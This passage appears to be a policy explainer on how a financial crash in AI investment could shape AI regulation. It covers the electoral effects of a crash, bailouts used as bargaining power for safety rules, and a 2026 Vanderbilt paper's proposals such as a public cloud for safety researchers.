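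Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, say that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. Furman's simulation implies only a mild slowdown if the boom ends, and the EPI economist Josh Bivens doubts the popular claim that only AI spending kept the United States out of recession in early 2025. But if a financial panic lowered election-year growth by three percentage points, the party in office would lose about two percentage points of the vote, enough to decide many elections.

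Politicians have reason to fear passing a strict rule just before a crash. Even if bad debts caused the crash, AI companies and the opposition could blame the rule, and voters would struggle to judge who was right. A government that expected a crash might therefore delay regulation, although waiting would not make the debts safer.

After a crash, the argument that regulation would endanger growth would be much weaker. Companies would already have stopped building, so regulation could hardly be blamed for halting construction, and people who had lost money would want someone punished. Earlier financial crashes usually led to stricter rules, but those rules dealt with the cause of the crash. If hidden debt caused this one, for example, legislators could tighten accounting rules without requiring anyone to test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

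A crash could also make the government eager to rescue the industry. Officials might postpone safety rules to help companies recover, and companies short of money might cut their safety teams or release models early. If the government lent these companies money or bought their shares, officials would have another reason to regulate them lightly.

A rescue would also give the government bargaining power. In May 2009 ten carmakers accepted stricter national fuel-economy standards while two of them, General Motors and Chrysler, needed federal loans to survive. A government could require safety tests in return for rescuing an AI company. It would have to set the conditions before handing over the money, because the company would have less reason to agree afterward.

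*After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, urges policymakers to start debating their response before a crash happens. It recommends that Congress restrict the risky financing that might cause one and that the government prosecute related fraud. If data centers lose their customers, Congress could turn them into a public cloud, which is computing power that the government makes available for public purposes. Some of it could go to safety researchers, who would otherwise compete with AI companies for the same chips. Congress could also fund research that companies abandon.
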